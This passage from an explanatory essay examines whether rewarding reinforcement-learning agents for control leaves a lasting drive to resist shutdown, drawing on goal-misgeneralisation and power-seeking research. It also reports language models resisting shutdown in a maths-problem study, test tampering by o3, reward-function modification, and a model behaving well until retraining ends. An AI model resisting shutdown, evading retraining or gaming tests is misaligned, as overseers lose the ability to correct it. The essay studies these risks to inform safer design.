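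Training a new policy from scratch might have helped on its own, because networks can overfit to their earliest experience. Mark and colleagues checked this by training another new policy on the same recordings but leaving the bonus in the reward. It did much worse than the policy trained on the task reward alone, which is fairly direct evidence that the bonus itself was distorting behaviour.

Mark and colleagues also found that the bonus didn't fade by itself. In a task with a robot hand it stayed above zero, and in a large maze it rose during training. In theory, a novelty bonus should shrink as the agent becomes familiar with its surroundings. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves this for bonuses that measure how much the agent learns about its environment. Mark and colleagues attribute the difference between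 theory and their results to limited training time, which leaves much of a large environment unexplored.

An empowerment bonus is meant to last. The control panel gives the robot 4 bits on its thousandth visit, just as on its first. Caron and colleagues warn that a lasting intrinsic reward can bias an agent away from the best policy for its task. This concern applies more strongly to an empowerment bonus than to a novelty bonus. A separate policy should avoid the direct effect of either, because it never receives the bonus.

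The improvement is unlikely to be the same size with an empowerment bonus. A novelty bonus draws an agent away from familiar places, whereas an empowerment bonus keeps it wherever it has the most control. The off state also gives the agent no empowerment, however familiar that state is, so an empowerment bonus may leave a stronger habit of avoiding shutdown than a novelty bonus does. Mark and colleagues did not test for this habit, because they measured task success and their experiments had no off switch.

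In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022) trained the two policies at the same time instead of one after the other. In one test, the agent had to walk along a corridor to a goal and stay there. In some versions the corridor continued past the goal, so a novelty bonus rewarded the agent for walking on.

The separate task policy was generally less sensitive to the size of the bonus and how fast it faded, and in some tasks it reached high returns after up to 40% fewer episodes. With one learning method and one novelty bonus, separating the policies raised the average return from −0.33 to 0.55 in a long corridor, but lowered it from 0.94 to 0.65 in a grid where the agent had to find a single rewarding route. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that training became unstable when the two policies diverged, because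 the task policy then had to learn from behaviour unlike its own.

If the robot that collects the training data resists every shutdown order, the data contain no example of compliance. Mark and colleagues needed a cautious learning method that avoids relying on actions missing from the data, because an ordinary method's value estimates exploded and it failed to learn a useful policy. The same caution could lead a new policy trained on the robot's data to resist shutdown too, even though it never received the bonus and loses 1 each time it resists.

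Schäfer and colleagues reduced the instability by penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much they differ. If designers apply this penalty to the task policy, it can copy the exploring policy's habit of resisting orders. Suppose the exploring policy complies with 1% of orders and resisting an order loses 1 unit of task reward. With a penalty weight of 1, the best task policy complies only 2.7% of the time, but with a weight of 0.1 it complies 99.6% of the time. If resisting loses nothing, the task policy matches the exploring policy's 1% at any positive weight.

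Designers could add the missing recordings, in which the robot obeys an order and shuts down. They would still need a penalty for resisting, because the task reward alone would not train the new policy to follow those recordings rather than the ones in which the robot stays on.

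## Whether a rewarded drive for control becomes a goal

If the robot still resists shutdown after its designers have removed the bonus, it may have kept only a habit, such as driving to the left-hand wall whenever it hears the order. Or it may have learned to pursue control itself, and could then find ways of keeping control that it never used in training. Designers can look for a habit in the situations where the robot learned it. A goal is harder to find, because it can show up in places they never thought to check. (The robot calculations in this section are again original, not published results.)

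### Telling a habit from a goal

Here, an agent has control as a goal if it seeks control in new situations, by new means, and even when doing so hurts its performance on the task.

Suppose the designers move the robot to another building, where the person with the off switch stands by the left-hand wall and a loose crate could block the doorway between the robot and that person. A robot with only a habit drives left and gets switched off, whereas a robot with a goal of control pushes the crate into the doorway, which it has never done before.

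But if the robot still has a door to watch, it may block the doorway only to protect its task reward. The designers should therefore test it where control doesn't help with the task and getting control means giving up some task reward. Losing task reward doesn't by itself show that control is a goal, because a robot that drives left out of habit can lose task reward too.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) formalise a similar distinction in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They compare two explanations of an agent's path, that it is pursuing some reward function or that it is a "device" following a fixed rule for reacting to what it observes. If the first explanation makes the path more probable, on average, and the agent earns little task reward, they call the failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent is competently pursuing a goal that fitted its training rewards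 but wasn't the intended one.

They checked this on a 20 × 20 grid. When the goal had moved and the path led efficiently to its old position, the method gave a 99.99% probability that a goal-directed agent had produced the path. The probability was 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and wandered at random when it started elsewhere. The researchers constructed these paths by hand, and they say the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger worlds, so designers would need simpler tests for a real robot.

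Passing the test doesn't reveal exactly which goal the agent has. In the video game CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay against the wall at the right end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. To find out whether it had learned to go right or to reach the wall, they made the wall passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. Designers who inspected only the robot's value estimates could therefore be wrong about what it will do.

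### Reward as a training signal

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent trained on R + βE won't necessarily come to want both parts of its reward. He is writing about policy-gradient methods that adjust an agent's actions directly, without a model of the world. In these methods, reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. A robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin gets better at spotting rubbish and picking it up, but it need never think about the reward. Turner would call it a reward optimiser only if it reliably chose the reward when it could have either the reward or the finished job, but not both.

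He also explains why proofs that learning finds the optimal policy don't settle the question. The proofs assume that the agent explores enough to discover every large reward, but a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. The robot's shutdown threshold also assumes an optimal policy, so it has the same limitation.

The argument weakens the case that an empowerment bonus will give an agent the goal of control. The robot may learn to drive to the panel, or to seek the sight of a dial, without learning to seek options in general. But the argument gives designers no more reason to rely on removing the bonus, because deleting a reward does not erase what the network has already learned from it.

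Turner's argument is also less reassuring about control than about reward. He expects an agent to pursue something that accompanied reward in training, such as clean floors, before it pursues the reward signal itself. An empowerment bonus makes control one of the things that accompany reward, so an agent could pursue control for its own sake without pursuing the bonus calculated from it.

In a footnote, Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want to control its own reward button, if only to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. Further training without the bonus would be such a change. If the robot already had a goal of control and understood its training, it would have a reason to avoid retraining, or to behave well until retraining ended. Nothing suggests that an agent on a five-by-five grid could do this, but the possibility makes removing the bonus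 less dependable for more capable systems.

In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner keeps the main claims of his earlier argument but says he had overlooked how much language models know before reinforcement learning begins. He had argued that an agent learns what it cares about before it has any concept of reward, but a language model has already read about reward, and presumably about power and self-preservation too. A bonus for control could therefore strengthen a concept the model already has, which seems an easier route to a general goal than starting from scratch in a grid environment.

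### Keys and Chests

Langosco and colleagues' Keys and Chests experiment shows that an agent can keep pursuing something that is no longer useful. The agent moves through a maze, picking up keys and opening chests. Each chest uses up one key. The agent gets a reward for every chest it opens and nothing for the keys.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and it made sense to collect every one. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. The agent still took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

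Langosco and colleagues say the agent had learned to collect as many keys as possible and sometimes visit chests. They suggest this was easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than it earned rewards.

An optimal agent would have stopped collecting keys once it had as many as it could use, since extra keys only delayed the reward. So even without a bonus, an agent can learn to pursue something instrumentally useful as if it were a goal. Similarly, a robot that often needed control to do its job might keep collecting control when the job no longer requires it.

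Even for keys, the evidence is limited. The researchers describe the hoarding but don't count how often it happened. They report much less reward in the test mazes, but changing the numbers of keys and chests can also change how much reward is available. The agent that chased the pictures of its own keys seems to have been drawn to how keys look rather than to what they are for. It sought keys in a new situation and to its own disadvantage, but it used the same means as before.

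Keys and Chests is even weaker evidence about a drive that designers reward directly. The agent's reward never changed, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a reward is removed. A direct bonus probably teaches an agent to seek control more reliably than the occasional usefulness of control does, because the agent receives the bonus at every step. This is a reason to expect a stronger drive during training, but it doesn't show how much of the drive would remain afterwards.

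If designers deploy the robot straight after training with the bonus and it seeks control, it is doing what its training rewarded. Langosco and colleagues would class this as a badly specified reward. If the designers instead follow the bonus training with training on the task reward alone until the robot does well, and it then gives up task reward for control in a new situation, that is goal misgeneralisation.

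### Training on the situations that matter

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random locations in just 2% of CoinRun training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin.

A small share of revealing levels isn't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built their own version of Keys and Chests and two games about a mouse looking for cheese. Their ordinary Keys and Chests levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and their revealing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The agent can open at most three chests in either kind of level, so the total available reward is the same. They varied the share of revealing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%.

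With standard training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, the agent collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of its training levels were revealing ones. The threshold was also about 10% in one of the mouse games, but only about 1% in the other.

Training on levels that reveal a wrong goal may not be enough if those levels are rare. It has been proved that a policy with the wrong goal can pass as nearly optimal if such levels are rare enough and training stops once a policy is nearly optimal on average. Suppose the robot earns 100 in each episode and gets a shutdown order in one episode out of a thousand. If it loses 1 by resisting, always resisting reduces its average reward by 0.001, or a thousandth of one per cent, which few designers would notice.

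Their remedy is to train the agent on the levels where it has the most regret, meaning the largest gap between the reward it gets and the best it could have got. A second program, the adversary, keeps finding such levels for the agent to train on. The robot has a regret of 1 in the shutdown episodes and none in the episodes it already handles perfectly, so the adversary would concentrate on shutdown. The researchers prove that a policy with close to the lowest possible regret is also close to optimal for the intended goal on any mix of the levels it could have faced.

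The method helped in most cases. Using its most flexible adversary and the exact value of the best possible reward, it trained the agent to pursue the right goal in all three games at every nonzero share of revealing levels tested, including one in 100,000. But designers usually have to estimate that value from the agent's own attempts. In Keys and Chests, the same adversary with estimated regret did worse than standard training. Chests are rare in the revealing levels, so the agent seldom scored well there by chance, and the program underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

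The method also assumes that designers can build the revealing situations and reward the right behaviour in them. If resisting shutdown loses no task reward, it produces no regret, so nothing leads the adversary to pick those episodes. Designers would still need to penalise resistance, as they would in ordinary retraining.

### How many goals fit the training

A trained agent's behaviour can be consistent with many goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramár (2023) asked how many of these goals would make the agent avoid shutdown.

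Krakovna and Kramár define the training-compatible goal set as the set of all reward functions that make the agent's actions optimal in the states it visited during training. In CoinRun, this set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level. They assume that the agent learns one goal chosen at random from this set.

Now the agent arrives in a new state, from which it can't get back to any state it visited in training. One action shuts it down. Its goal assigns some reward to the off state, which the agent collects once. The other actions lead to different new states, some of which are recurrent, meaning the agent can keep returning to them and collect their reward each time.

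Suppose a goal assigns a reward of 10 to the off state and 1 to a recurrent state that the agent can visit the equivalent of five times, after discounting. Shutdown is then worth 10 and staying on is worth 5, so shutdown is the best choice. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth 1 and staying on worth 50, so the agent avoids shutdown. The swapped goal fits the training equally well, because the agent visited neither state in training.

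The swap works for any goal in the set that favours shutdown, as long as the discounted number of visits, V, is more than 1. If shutdown is optimal, the off state's reward must be at least V times the recurrent state's. After the swap, the state the agent can revisit has the larger reward.

If there are n suitable recurrent states, each goal that favours shutdown has n different swapped versions that don't. No two swaps lead to the same goal. At least

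n / (n + 1)

of the goals that settle the choice therefore make the agent avoid shutdown. With nine suitable states, that is 90%.

The share rises with the discount factor because more states become suitable. At γ = 0.9, a state where the agent can stay forever is suitable if the agent can reach it up to 21 steps later than it could reach the off state. At γ = 0.99, the limit is 458 steps.

Krakovna and Kramár list what they had to assume:

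- The agent learns a goal during training.
- That goal is a random choice from the compatible set.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't reach any training state from the new one.

They ask for further work on how likely these assumptions are to hold. A learned goal with negative rewards, such as a penalty for using battery charge, could make shutdown attractive. A robot told to stop on its usual floor can still reach the places it trained in, so the theorem doesn't cover the most ordinary case.

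*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also by Thorstad, disputes Krakovna and Kramár's assumption that a trained agent chooses at random in new situations. A person who has learned that stealing is wrong would leave someone's unattended albino snake alone, even if they had never been in that situation. Under the assumption, an agent trained not to steal goats or garden snakes would still be as likely to take the albino snake as to walk away. Thorstad replies that modern networks learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. He grants that training may contain too few shutdown requests and that adding more would be sensible, but he says the theorem doesn't support that point.

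This seems right about the 90% figure, which depends on treating unfamiliar states as having no learned value. A real network will give them values similar to those of familiar states, and whether that makes it safer depends on what it learned in the familiar states.

### How a bonus changes the compatible goals

The kind of generalization that Thorstad's objection relies on could also make an agent with an empowerment bonus less safe. If networks carry general lessons into new situations, an agent that earned reward for control in thousands of training situations may well carry over the lesson that control is good. It might then resist an unfamiliar off switch, just as an agent that learned that theft is bad won't steal an unfamiliar snake.

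The bonus changes the set of compatible goals only if it changes what the agent does in training. At β = 0.5, the robot leaves the door for the panel, so a goal of watching the door no longer fits its behaviour. At β = 0.1, it stays at the door, as it would without the bonus. The compatible set is then the same as without the bonus if training contains no shutdown orders and no idle time. But if people order the robot to stop after its watch, it resists, and goals that favour complying are no longer compatible.

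Later training on the task reward alone returns a goal to the set only if it changes the robot's behaviour. If resisting and complying earn the same reward, the robot may keep resisting, in which case the goals that favour complying stay out of the set.

The set also leaves out part of what the network learns. Even when the bonus doesn't change what the robot does, a critic trained on the mixed reward has to learn how much control each position offers to predict that reward accurately. So two robots that behave identically in training can have learned different things about control, and a random choice from the compatible set can't represent that difference.

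Adding control to a learned goal can have a large effect. Suppose a robot in a new situation can either shut down or enter a single state where it can stay forever, and its goal gives each option a random reward between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, staying is worth ten times its per-step reward, so the robot prefers shutdown only 5% of the time. The theorem guarantees only that the robot prefers to stay on under at least half of the goals. If the goal also includes a reward of 0.2 per step for control, staying is worth at least 2 and shutdown at most 1, so the robot always avoids shutdown.

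### Evidence from language models

Developers reward language models for many kinds of behaviour, so studying these models might show whether a rewarded disposition turns into something more general. The results provide only indirect evidence.

Turner's follow-up cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which the AI developer Anthropic tried to gradually nudge its model Claude towards modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner thinks this supports his view that reinforcement learning doesn't readily produce agents that pursue reward for its own sake. A commenter on the follow-up partly disagrees. They think models such as OpenAI's o3 do seem to want to "solve the task", sometimes by tampering with tests in ways training never specifically rewarded, though probably only in certain coding situations. If so, a rewarded tendency can spread to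 new methods without becoming a goal the model pursues everywhere, though neither observation concerns a reward for control.

Shutdown experiments give more direct evidence of behaviour but less direct evidence of its cause. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time and went on to answer more problems.

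Adding an instruction to comply reduced shutdown resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction, it resisted 2% of the time. A team at Google DeepMind later found that explaining to three models how to shut themselves down eliminated their resistance.

That pattern looks more like confusion about which instruction took priority than like a goal of control, since a model that valued control for its own sake would have less reason to give it up after one clear sentence. The models were also in the middle of a task, so staying on was useful for finishing it. Because the researchers tested models that were already trained, their results can't show which rewards produced the resistance or whether it would outlast a change in those rewards.

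### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained agents with an empowerment bonus, removed it and then tested whether they still seek control. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. It compared 24 intrinsic objectives, covering curiosity, entropy and competency, in one learning system and tested how well the resulting world models transferred to new vision tasks. Rewards for novelty, both within an episode and over the agent's lifetime, gave the best results. The same kind of comparison could test for leftover drives if researchers also measured what the agents seek after training.

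A direct experiment could use the door-watching robot in many different buildings. The researchers would train separate groups of robots on:

- the task reward alone
- the task reward plus an empowerment bonus, at β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1
- the task reward plus a novelty bonus of the same average size
- the task reward plus the same empowerment values shuffled among the states, so that the bonus pays for particular places whether or not they offer control
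- the task reward plus empowerment as potential-based shaping.

The shuffled bonus is the most important comparison because it gives as much reward as the real one. If both leave the agent with the same behaviour, the cause is having had any bonus at all, rather than having been rewarded for control.

The researchers would then remove each bonus, deploying some robots unchanged and putting others through the three routes that involve more training. During the extra training, they would vary how often someone orders a shutdown, from never to one episode in ten, and whether resisting carries a penalty. They should compare robots with similar task scores, so that they don't mistake clumsiness for obedience. They should count each separately trained robot as one observation, however many test episodes it completes, and train at least ten in every group.

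In the tests, the robots would face devices and off switches they had never seen. A robot might ignore a new device only because it can't tell that the device does anything. The training buildings should contain many kinds of controls, and the researchers should check that the robots can use unfamiliar ones when a task requires it.

The simplest measure is how often each robot obeys an order to stop. A better one is how much task reward it gives up for control that it doesn't need. The researchers could increase the task reward the robot must give up until it declines the extra control half the time, then divide that amount by the number of extra bits. If the amount is 0.05 per step for 2 extra bits, the robot acts as though it still had an empowerment weight of 0.025, a quarter of the original weight, β = 0.1.

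Tests with the control panel could then separate three things the robot might have kept:

| Situation after removal | Habit of driving to the panel | Goal of reaching the panel | Goal of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel works, usual route open | Goes | Goes | Goes |
| Panel works, usual route blocked | Gets stuck | Finds another way | Finds another way |
| Panel visibly disconnected | Goes | Goes | Stays away |
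| Unfamiliar device offers the same control elsewhere | Ignores it | Ignores it | Goes to it |

The last two rows matter most for safety. A robot that keeps visiting a dead panel wastes time, and its designers can fix that by removing the panel. If the robot instead gives up task reward to cross the building to an unfamiliar device, it would probably look for control in places its designers hadn't thought of.
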